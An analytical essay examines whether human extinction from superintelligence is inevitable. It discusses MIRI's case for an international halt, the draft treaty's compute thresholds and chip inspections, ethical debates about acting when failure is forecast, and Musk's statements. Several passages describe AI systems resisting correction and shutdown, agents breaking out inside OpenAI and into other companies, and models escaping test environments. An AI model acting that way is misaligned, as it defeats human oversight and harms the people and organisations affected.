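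Superintelligence can kill everyone only if somebody builds it. So if the whole 90% comes from superintelligence, MIRI's leaders must think there is at least a 90% chance that somebody builds it when governments do not intervene, and at least a 90% chance that it then kills everyone. Two chances of 95% would be just enough, since 0.95 × 0.95 is 0.9025.

Their reasons for the second of those chances mostly concern how companies make AI today. Engineers don't write in an AI's goals directly. They run an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what goals the system has. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced a love of sugar. A system that pursued an unintended goal very capably would have reason to resist correction, avoid shutdown and gather resources,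 whatever the goal was. Engineers normally learn from failures like this, but they might not get another chance after the first serious one.

MIRI expects that there are ways, in principle, to build AI without these defects, so a halt could end once people learned how to align a superintelligence, even if that is very hard. If alignment were impossible, a halt would have to last forever, and every year would bring another chance for it to break down.

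*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out the following month, also predicts everyone's death only if somebody builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Its last two chapters, "Shut It Down" and "Where There's Life, There's Hope", argue that people can still prevent superintelligence from being built.

The strength of the claim varies between texts. The book says that everyone will die, while Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, wrote that this was "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with such techniques, which would also fit a probability of 60%. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported Soares's view that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, an estimate that accounts for what people will actually do. Someone can believe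 that and also put the probability of doom without a halt above 90%, because superintelligence might take longer than ten years or governments might act.

One passage in *The Problem* is harder to reconcile with the rest. MIRI writes that survival will probably require a long delay, perhaps of several generations of researchers, and that it seems "extremely unlikely" that the world has that much time. This probably describes the present course, since the essay later calls for a halt to create the missing time. Read alone, though, the passage comes close to saying that survival is extremely unlikely. As with "Death With Dignity", a careful reader can work out the intended meaning, but the text is easy to quote misleadingly.

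MIRI's most immediate request, which is smaller than a halt, is for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to shut down frontier AI projects if they decide to. Governments would identify the companies and hardware involved, move advanced AI work into a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who gives the order. People who think extinction unlikely might want this too, since it could help with lesser accidents. The comment *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly backs the off switch but somewhat disagrees with a long halt. Governments would still have to use the switch in time, and *The Problem* defines the point of no return as the moment somebody achieves superintelligence.

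### How the draft agreement would work

In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty for the halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They start from a problem Yudkowsky raised in 2021. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Yudkowsky had used delays of about this length to argue that persuading a few projects was futile, whereas Scher and colleagues use them to argue that the agreement must cover every country.

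The United States and China would lead the halt, since they are far ahead in AI and have the power to bring others in. They would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously and might later admit other powerful states. A technical body would run the inspections. Other countries would join because they came to fear superintelligence or because members offered them security and access to AI. If neither was enough, members would use sanctions to get them to join.

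**Limits on training.** The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The main text gives the limits for training and for chips. MIRI's *Summary*, an abridged version published in May 2026, also lists a limit for post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
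| Training | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the banned level, and by 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

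The H100 is a specialised AI chip from Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025 and form a cluster about as large as a well-funded university laboratory's. A rough calculation suggests why the threshold is set at sixteen. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen running continuously would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a model that required approval, but would struggle to train a banned one.

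A halt would have to restrict research as well as computing power, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. On the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and inspectors would have to watch clusters a hundred times smaller. Eventually they would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

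The draft would ban or control research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods of spreading a training run over many locations. It would permit narrow work such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The writers say they are not excited about restricting research and that doing so is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce these limits partly because so few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to do the restricted research.

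**Verification.** The draft assumes that the two leading powers will suspect each other of cheating. Software is easy to hide, so inspectors would concentrate on chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory onwards. To find chips already sold, governments would use company records, intelligence services, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

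Under MIRI's proposal, a laboratory that wanted to train a model between the two thresholds would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it. The two governments would also keep spying on each other. MIRI borrows most of these arrangements from arms control treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

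A country accused of a violation would have five days to respond. Members could then impose sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on assets. If nothing else worked, or in an emergency, they could carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities where someone was trying to build superintelligence. The TIME article also proposed an airstrike, but here members would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the work stopped.

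Governments would lift the restrictions when building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest some tests, such as a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They describe the halt as postponing superintelligence, potentially by decades. A country could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

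MIRI lists several drawbacks of a halt. People would go without useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and a government could abuse its new powers to track researchers. MIRI answers the last worry by saying that on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison is fair if alignment succeeds. But MIRI thinks it far more likely that nobody would control the superintelligence, so the case for accepting the drawbacks rests on the danger of extinction.

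### "If implemented today"

In their summary of the draft, Scher and colleagues say they believe the plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". They concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

The second admission doesn't mean doom is locked in, because governments can change their minds. The first is more worrying. The plan depends on AI needing many expensive chips and on nobody having yet trained a system that could do serious damage just by running. Scher and colleagues explain that once somebody has trained a model that can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Those controls would be more invasive. More chips will also spread around the world, and governments may build secret data centres.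 Scher and colleagues conclude that the window for setting up robust monitoring is narrowing.

MIRI's abridged version of May 2026 repeats neither the claim of technical sufficiency nor the remark about the window. That may mean very little, since the summary compresses more than fifty pages into a few and describes the 2025 text without revising it. The training thresholds are the same. On political will, the summary adds that it is often true that governments lack the will for a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't". A near miss, a popular movement or better-informed officials might change their minds.

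The summary also sets out a gradual path. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure lines between officials and warn each other of large training runs. Later they would test verification methods together and negotiate binding limits. Each step is easier to imagine than the whole treaty, but so many steps take time, and the treaty becomes less valuable the longer negotiations last.

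In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, written for the book's anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe a year in which AI agents took over hours-long programming tasks, an Anthropic model showed hacking ability that only nation states had possessed, and agents got loose inside OpenAI and began to break into other companies. The title and the list of events suggest that they think time is shorter. But they evidently do not consider the outcome settled, because they also celebrate "still being alive and fighting", give away a thousand copies of the book, and tell readers that "we need all hands on deck".

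In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence might arrive by early 2028 without a slowdown, and that AI would probably automate much of AI research in 2027. He thought that in a substantial share of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He recommended lobbying the companies and the state of California because they could move faster than most governments. If he is right, the simpler version of MIRI's treaty, which mainly restricts training, could be out of date before the two powers finish negotiating it. Something could still be done, but it would be harder and more intrusive than what MIRI proposed in 2025.

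### Would a halt hold?

The most obvious doubt is about cheating. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given a few months before the draft came out, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless uses of AI chips from dangerous ones. MIRI proposes to keep large numbers of chips only where inspectors can examine them, and to shut down any facility whose work they cannot verify. To the worry about hidden chips, MIRI replies that frontier training needs thousands of them. That reply holds only as long as training needs that many chips, so the plan depends heavily on the ban on research.

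The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan. Inspectors can't track ideas the way they can count chips, and a few people with a good idea might not need many chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would fail if somebody found a different way of building AI that used far less computing power. They hope to prevent this by stopping the research early. They argue that few people have the necessary skills, which is reasonable for language models but less so for an approach that nobody has invented yet.

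A country could also break the agreement openly. The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and a government that seized them could quickly start a large training run. If the chips and the factories were destroyed instead, a defector would need perhaps a decade to rebuild. The draft considers this option but chooses the milder one as a compromise between safety and what politicians might accept. It expresses optimism that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

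That optimism seems more justified for small countries than for the United States and China. The Executive Council decides unanimously, and at first it has only two members. If inspectors caught either country cheating, the council presumably could not condemn that country without its own vote. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and threats, as in nuclear deterrence. This could work if both governments were convinced that a rival's superintelligence would kill them too, but it would work much less well if either thought it would gain from building one.

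It is hard to judge whether governments are coming to share that conviction. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) reported with some scorn that Amodei had called in September 2026 for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, common standards among democracies, and as much coordination as possible with authoritarian governments. The same month, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky noted in *We’re all going to die?* (2026) that China's state security minister had described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure, and that the country's internet regulator had warned of models escaping from their test environments. A government that fears AI has a reason to make a deal, but one that mainly fears American AI also has a reason to build its own.

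Some people who share much of MIRI's alarm want to slow AI development instead of halting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Governments would have to do less than under a halt, and researchers could study more advanced systems along the way. Scher and colleagues concede that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough. They think governments should prepare for a long halt because they can always shorten it.

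Advocates of a shorter pause often hope that AI will do the alignment research. MIRI replies that an AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment, and that one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. MIRI calls the plan an irresponsible gamble but does not say that it must fail, a claim with less support.

Alexander agrees that a global pause offers the best chance of survival and that people should work hard for one, but he objects to people who would sacrifice the backup plan for it. If the race goes on, he wants careful companies to reach the front, stop just short of superintelligence, and use their lead to work on alignment. He criticises the demand that such companies stop at once, whatever their competitors do.

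He could be right, given Ana's numbers. Suppose a careful company shuts down in protest, and this raises the chance of a halt from 5% to 5.5%. It would also leave the race to reckless companies, which might raise the chance of doom without a halt from 97% to 98%. Ana's overall probability of doom would then rise from 93.2% to 93.7%, so the protest would make everyone less safe even though it made a halt more likely.

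MIRI would dispute that the careful company was doing much good. In *The Problem*, MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could recognise a solution that would not kill everyone, because too few people are able to reject bad ideas and too many have reasons to promote them. If a careful company makes no difference to the 97%, its departure does not raise the risk. The two sides disagree about what companies can achieve, and neither can settle that by citing its overall p(doom). The disagreement also does not directly affect the draft agreement, since MIRI itself estimates that an American pause alone would gain only about six months.

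### Which of Ana's numbers does MIRI need?

To campaign for a halt, MIRI has to believe, like Ana, that a halt would make doom much less likely. She put the chance of doom at 20% with a halt and 97% without one. MIRI also has to believe that campaigning can raise the chance of a halt, which Ana put at 5%.

MIRI has published its own figure for only one of Ana's estimates, the 97% chance of doom without a halt, which it puts at "upward of 90%". It gives no figure for doom after a halt, but its claim that its plan would be technically sufficient implies that the risk would be much lower while the plan held. Over several decades, the treaty might collapse or researchers might make no progress. If Ana put doom after a halt at 50% instead of 20%, raising the chance of a halt from 5% to 15% would lower her total by 4.7 points instead of 7.7, which would still make the campaign well worth running.

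MIRI's call also assumes that a halt can work even with careless governments that a campaign might push into signing. Its proposed inspectors, chip counts and threats are meant to make a halt work among governments that would otherwise cheat.

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for the programme, so it does not depend on the 97% figure. If the chance of doom were 10% without a halt and 2% with one, a campaign that raised the chance of a halt by ten percentage points would lower the overall chance of doom by 0.8 points, saving about 64 million lives in expectation.

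MIRI's call for a halt also doesn't depend on the 93% total, or on any particular chance that governments will agree, as long as that chance is above zero and people can raise it. But MIRI must reject Ben's view that the chance of doom is 93% with or without a halt, because if he were right, counting chips to enforce one would not reduce the risk.

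## Is expecting governments to fail the same as saying nothing can be done?

The subtitle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. In September 2025, WIRED argued that "would" should be "will", because even Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the world to take the steps that could prevent that outcome. Both told the magazine they expected to die because of AI.

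Soares said in The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) that he doesn't save for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason. Tangermann, in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, turned this expectation into an assumption that AI had "guaranteed the downfall of humanity".

Saying that a remedy exists seems an empty comfort if governments almost certainly won't use it. Ana says that doom is avertable because a halt would probably work, but she also says that governments will almost certainly not agree to one. A parent who wants to know whether her children will grow up may not care whether governments are unable or unwilling to save them.

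WIRED was right about what Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But the "would" in the subtitle depends on the "if" in the title, and changing it to "will" replaces an argument about a technology with a forecast about politics. They believe both, but they could be wrong about only one. If the United States and China signed an effective treaty next year, the forecast would look too gloomy, but that wouldn't affect the argument about what superintelligence would do.

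In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast interview from the same month, Soares told the host, Jon Bateman, "I'm not here saying we're going to die." He said he was there to point out a big issue on which countries needed to come together, as they did to protect the ozone layer. This is hard to reconcile with the WIRED interview if both remarks are forecasts. More probably, he was describing the request he wanted his audience to take away rather than making a prediction.

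### A patient who could stop drinking

Suppose a man has liver disease caused by alcohol. His doctor thinks he would probably live for many years if he stopped drinking, but she has watched him relapse four times and expects the disease to kill him. A second man has the same disease at a stage where stopping would no longer help. Her forecast is about the same for both men, but she offers the first one counselling, medication and another appointment, and makes the second one comfortable. It would be a terrible mistake to treat the first man like the second because she expected him to fail.

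For other purposes, only her forecast matters. If the first man's daughter is deciding whether to count on him for childcare in ten years, she needs to know how likely he is to be alive. It makes no difference to her plans whether he was unable to stop drinking or just didn't.

Saving for retirement is like the daughter's decision. Soares's savings won't affect whether AI kills everyone, so he only needs to consider how likely he is to be alive and need the money. Ana and Ben both put the probability of doom at 93%, and both might sensibly stop saving. They would differ over a decision that could affect the outcome, such as whether to join a campaign for a halt.

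The retirement remark is also weaker evidence of certainty than it sounds. Hendrycks told The Atlantic that he expected "everything is fully automated" by the time he could draw on a pension, if people were still around. Someone who expects machines to produce everything may see little point in a pension even if humanity survives. Gioino reported in 2026 that Soares had added nothing to his retirement account for a decade, which means he stopped before ChatGPT was released.

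Soares also told the magazine, "We've run out of time." He was talking about time to develop sufficient technological safeguards before the industry overtakes them, and MIRI gives that lack of time as its reason for wanting a halt. His remark would be close to a claim of lock-in if it covered every remedy.

### Professor Procrastinate

The doctor can separate her forecast from her view of what the patient can do. It is harder to say what someone ought to do when they probably won't follow through. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, usually with the example of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986.

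The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes it, the student will get no job. She is able to write the review, but if she agrees to, she will freely choose not to.

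Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do, while actualists think she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. The two sides can fully agree about what she is able to do and still disagree about which of those options should count when she works out her obligations. So even actualists, who give the most weight to predictions about what she will do, do not infer that she is unable to do something because she won't do it.

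Actualists have a good point about advice. In a harsher version of the case, the student will commit suicide if no job offer comes, and possibilism still requires the professor to agree to a review that she will never write. Similarly, signing a treaty could be worse than doing nothing if governments would then neglect it. Scott Alexander worries in *My AI Opinions* (2026) that a badly designed pause could give the lead to countries that don't pause, or calm the public without slowing AI much.

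The standard debate assumes that there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism*, a more recent paper on the debate, offers a solution for people who think that free choice requires an open future. Anyone forecasting a treaty likewise has only probabilities to go on. Suppose Ana thinks that doom is 97% likely without a treaty, 20% likely if governments sign one and keep it, and 99% likely if they sign one and it collapses. On those invented numbers, signing lowers the risk as long as governments have more than about a 2.5% chance of keeping the treaty. Someone who puts the same three figures at 20%, 10% and 25% should want governments to sign only if that chance is above one in three. Ana is more pessimistic about doom but needs much less faith in governments to favor signing, because a failed treaty would raise her risk only slightly.

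Critics of actualism complain that it lets people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty by being unreliable. A government could likewise excuse itself from signing a treaty by saying it would break the treaty. Possibilists answer that the professor has two kinds of obligation: she ought to agree and write the review, but given that she won't write it, she ought to decline. Timmerman, who defends a mixture of the two views, also has a practical "ought" that takes a person's failings into account. Ana can therefore say that governments ought to halt and that, given that they probably won't, researchers and companies ought to prepare for a world without a halt.

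A campaigner is like a friend whom the professor asks for advice. The friend should probably tell her to decline, even if possibilism is right about what she ought to do. The possibilist Fred Feldman gives the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Campaigners similarly have to consider how governments will respond to their advice, as well as whether it is correct.

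Smith also distinguished two senses of being able to do something later. In the looser sense, a person can do it if each step will be open to her at the time. In the stricter sense, she can do it only if wanting it now would lead her to do it then. The professor is able to write the review only in the looser sense. Two presidents who sincerely signed a halt in 2027 might be in the same position if their successors were going to abandon it in 2035. Inspections and penalties partly solve this problem because, like a deadline the professor could not ignore, they make it more likely that wanting a halt now will lead to one later.

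### Who is able to stop it?

The professor is one person, whereas a halt needs many people to act. No single citizen can stop superintelligence, and probably no single government can either, since Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months. But *Today might be my last birthday*, an essay from 2026, argues that if the United States cannot do it alone, it can do it with China, because a few companies control the supply of AI chips.

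If a bank vault has two locks and two people hold one key each, neither can open it alone, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody can open it. That mistake is easier to make about AI, where each participant sees only that their own efforts would not be enough.

Geoffrey Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. According to Reed, he said that one could probably list fewer than ten people who could slow AI down if they all agreed to. They would include the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He added that none of the company heads want to hear this. An agreement is easier to imagine among so few people, but each of them can still use the others' inaction as a reason not to act.

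In the interview with Soares, Bateman observed that Elon Musk had once warned that AI could wipe out humanity and now runs an AI company, on the grounds that somebody else would build it if he didn't. Bateman said Sam Altman had given a similar reason for OpenAI, that he did not trust Google. Each may be right about the others. But if every company races because it expects the others to race, that expectation is true only because they all act on it, and together they could make it false.

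It would be just as wrong to conclude that because humanity can halt AI, any one citizen can. But citizens are not powerless, because they can slightly raise the chance that governments act. Suppose ten million campaigners together raise the chance of a halt by ten percentage points. Ana's probability of doom is 77 points lower with a halt than without one, so by her estimates the campaigners would save about 620 million lives in expectation, or an average of about 60 each. Most of them might make no difference, though, while a few with access to a president might make nearly all of it.

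### How small can the chance of a halt get?

The lifeboat objection gets stronger as the chance of a halt falls. In the table, Ana's estimates remain 20% and 97%, and a hypothetical campaign doubles the odds of a halt, whatever they were initially.

| Chance of a halt before | Chance afterwards | Fall in p(doom), in percentage points | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 3.5 | 280 million |
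| 1% | 2% | 0.75 | 60 million |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.08 | 6 million |
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.00008 | 6,000 |

Even at one in a thousand, the campaign would be worth a great deal. At one in a million, it would still be correct to call the danger "avertable", because a halt would prevent most of it, but that would be nearly useless as advice, and the objection would be right in practice about a halt. Nobody can tell those two odds apart for a political event like this, which is a reason to distrust the bottom half of the table.

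People would have better things to do than campaign for a halt long before the chance of one got that low. If researchers could cut Ana's risk without a halt from 97% to 96%, her total risk would fall by 0.95 points. A campaign would have to raise the chance of a halt by about 1.2 points to do as much good. If both took the same money and effort, she should prefer the research to a campaign that raised the chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. That would be a reason to abandon the campaign, but she could conclude that nothing can be done only if every other route were as hopeless.

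The value of campaigning for a halt depends more on whether people can change its chances than on how low those chances are. Campaigning would be pointless if a halt had a 40% chance whatever anybody did, but very valuable if a good campaign could double a 1% chance. Very low chances are often hard to raise, because there tend to be many separate obstacles, but they are not necessarily fixed.

Few people have published estimates, and MIRI's staff describe the present situation without giving a number. Soares told Bateman that the appetite for a halt "isn't very high", which he attributed mostly to people not having noticed the issue. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, agreed in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that the political will seemed to be missing, and said he didn't know how to predict when it might appear.

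In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander imagines that the United States decides today that it wants a pause and approaches China. He gives the negotiations a 15% chance of producing a well-designed pause that satisfies both countries and most of the AI safety community. But he sees about a 40% chance that they reach such an agreement at some point before it is too late to stop a hostile AI. The second figure is higher, even though the United States might never ask, because a different administration could take over or people could become more alarmed. He sees a 50% chance of a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the arrival of COVID.

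Alexander's 40% is for a slow, agreed rate of progress that might give us 20 to 50 more years, not for MIRI's halt. He is less optimistic about stopping altogether. The only market price among these estimates is even less useful. In March 2026, a thinly traded market on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* page gave a 6% chance that the United States and China would sign an agreement before 2027 to restrict frontier AI research because of extinction risk. The deadline is so short that the price is little help in estimating the chance of a later halt.

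Alexander's estimates also show that someone can think a pause fairly likely without changing their p(doom) much. He had said 20% before he considered a pause realistic. If a pause has a 40% chance and removes all the danger, the figure should fall to 12%. He leaves it at 20%, partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in futures that were already safer, and partly because he expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries. He suspects his real figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it with the chance of one included, and admits he may just be attached to the number. He still supports campaigning for a pause, though nervously. Ana, by contrast, thinks a halt is unlikely but would change nearly everything.

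### When a forecast of failure helps to cause it

Bourgon thinks that talking about failure as inevitable makes it more likely. In his Clearer Thinking interview, he said he often comes across people who are worried about AI but "resigned", for instance in comments on advertisements for the book. He said that people known as doomers are in some sense the optimists, because they think society can govern the technology, while the company leaders who call the race inevitable do not.

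Forecasts that governments will fail could plausibly do harm by discouraging people from speaking up or from paying attention to governments. Soares told Bateman that many researchers who give AI a 25% chance of killing everyone would prefer a halt but say they don't believe one is possible. He also described elected officials who were frightened but felt unable to say so publicly. If he is right, each of them underestimates the support for a halt because the others are silent for the same reason. He has an obvious interest in believing that many people secretly agree with him. But *Today might be my last birthday* gives a first-hand example. Its author used to pay little attention to governments, thinking they could not be sane enough to intervene, and changed their approach after seeing that some officials would listen to scientists.

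Forecasts could be most self-fulfilling between governments. Suppose the United States and China would each join a halt only if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to join. If both put that chance at 5%, neither joins, and if both put it at 80%, both join. The forecasts seem accurate in either case, even though the technology and the two countries' interests are the same. An accurate forecast of failure would then not be evidence that success had been impossible.

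How much a forecast affects the chance of a halt depends on who makes it. An ordinary citizen who says that a halt has a 5% chance hardly changes that chance, and can give an honest number without worrying. A president who thinks that China would refuse may never ask, which would guarantee that there is no agreement. If a president with Ana's views took Alexander's 15% as the chance of success, asking would lower the risk of doom from 97% to about 85%, so the fact that the talks would probably fail would be a very poor reason not to ask.

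Bourgon's favourite precedent is from the Cold War. In the 1950s, he said, many smart people reasonably concluded from two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons that nuclear war was only a matter of time. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, and Bourgon credits it with helping to persuade him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. This probably gives the film too much credit, since Gorbachev did not come to power until 1985. But it also means that anyone who judged the prospects for disarmament in 1983 was leaving out Gorbachev, who would soon matter enormously.

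The precedent has limits, some of which Bourgon raised himself. Everyone had seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities, while nobody has seen a superintelligence. The bomb also had no great economic benefits to give up, apart from nuclear power. Bourgon admitted, too, that humanity had been lucky. People in the 1950s who expected a nuclear war might have been right about the odds, even though the war never happened.

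Nobody in these debates has measured how much damage gloomy political forecasts do, and Bourgon's claim that they make failure more likely is a reasonable guess. That guess doesn't justify exaggerating the chance of a treaty, since officials who found out would have less reason to trust the rest of the case. Bourgon asks only that people talk about a halt as something hard that humanity can do, which Ana could say without changing her 5%.

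## Who says the outcome can no longer be changed?

Most of the people who come closest to saying that nothing can be done about AI run AI companies, and most of them expect humanity to survive. They say that someone will build superintelligence no matter what others do, or that humans will lose control of it. None of these leaders says that human extinction is locked in, but a reader could conclude that it is by combining the claim that someone will build superintelligence regardless with MIRI's view of the danger.

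### Elon Musk

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops its own AI models, is the clearest example. He is known for putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, far below MIRI's estimate. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded him of that figure in July 2026, he replied only that the risk was "not zero", according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. According to a summary published with the transcript, he maintains the estimate, but he neither repeated nor withdrew it in that exchange.

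Musk used to campaign for a pause, and he signed the open letter of 2023, which Yudkowsky had thought too weak (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). But at the launch of his chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Someone can be reconciled to a risk without thinking it unavoidable, though, and can still try to reduce it.

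That December, Musk said on a podcast that he had been having nightmares about AI for days in a row. He said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" but couldn't, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s ‘AI Nightmares’* (2025). He also complained that people confuse what he predicts with what he wants.

He went further in the interview with The Economist, saying he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, since nobody can imagine chimpanzees being in charge of us. He saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. Even if there were a stop button, he said, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. When Minton Beddoes suggested that he had decided it was all inevitable and was going along for the ride, he replied, "Yes, pretty much."

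In December Musk wanted to slow AI down but thought he couldn't, and by July he also doubted that stopping it would be right. That doubt makes his belief that he couldn't slow it harder to trust, because someone who no longer wants to stop AI has little reason to look hard for a way to do it.

Musk also told The Economist, "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." He probably couldn't stop it alone. But Geoffrey Irving's list of fewer than ten people who could together slow AI down included the heads of the AI companies, and so presumably Musk.

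His own evidence for powerlessness suggests that he is bad at predicting the effects of his actions, not that they have no effect. He said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had close to a monopoly on AI. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, and both companies sped up the race, which he had not intended. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", but his decision to found one company had changed the pace of a whole industry.

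Musk does think some things can still be changed. At one point in the transcript, a speaker says the only thing left to try is to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome". The transcript attributes this to the interviewer, but the speaker then immediately describes creating OpenAI, so it is almost certainly Musk. He also backed a proposal for a regulator run jointly by companies and government, and suggested that rival laboratories hold regular calls and review each other's models early. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Люди більше не контролюватимуть суперінтелект* (2026) that he saw giving AI the right values as the main task. These suggestions make sense only if the chance of catastrophe can still change.

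### Why build first what nobody can control?

Musk recorded that interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). The disclosure doesn't seem to have changed his plans. In August he addressed the staff of Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He reportedly told them that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first.

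Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, mocked this reasoning. He asked why it matters who builds the AI first if nobody will be able to control it, and compared the reasoning to expecting a nuclear apocalypse and rushing to build the biggest bomb.

A reasonable answer is that if the first builder sets the AI's values and those values last, it could matter enormously who is first, even though nobody stays in charge afterwards. Parents, similarly, can't control their children forever but have a good deal of influence over what sort of adults they become. Musk has said something like this in another interview. He expected humans eventually to make up less than 1% of all intelligence, and hoped to give AI values that would spread intelligence through the universe, with humans "along for the ride".

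In expressing that hope, Musk treats it as acceptable for machines to replace humans as the main form of intelligence, provided the machines value the right things and some people are still around. Someone who counts permanent loss of control as doom would say Musk considers doom nearly certain and doesn't much mind, while someone who counts only deaths would call him an optimist.

Landymore's other complaint is harder to answer. Musk gave the Cursor staff no good reason to think his company would choose better values than its rivals. The day before he presented Grok 4, the company's chatbot attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and the company had to delete the posts. If its engineers could not reliably set a chatbot's values in 2025, it is hard to see why being first to superintelligence would help.

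If Musk thinks there is a 90% chance that humans lose control of AI, and that AI kills everyone only if they do, then his overall risk estimate of 10–20% implies about an 11–22% chance of extinction after losing control. Yudkowsky would put that chance close to 100%. They agree that humans could not control a superintelligence built soon, but disagree about how it would treat us and whether anyone can prevent it from being built.

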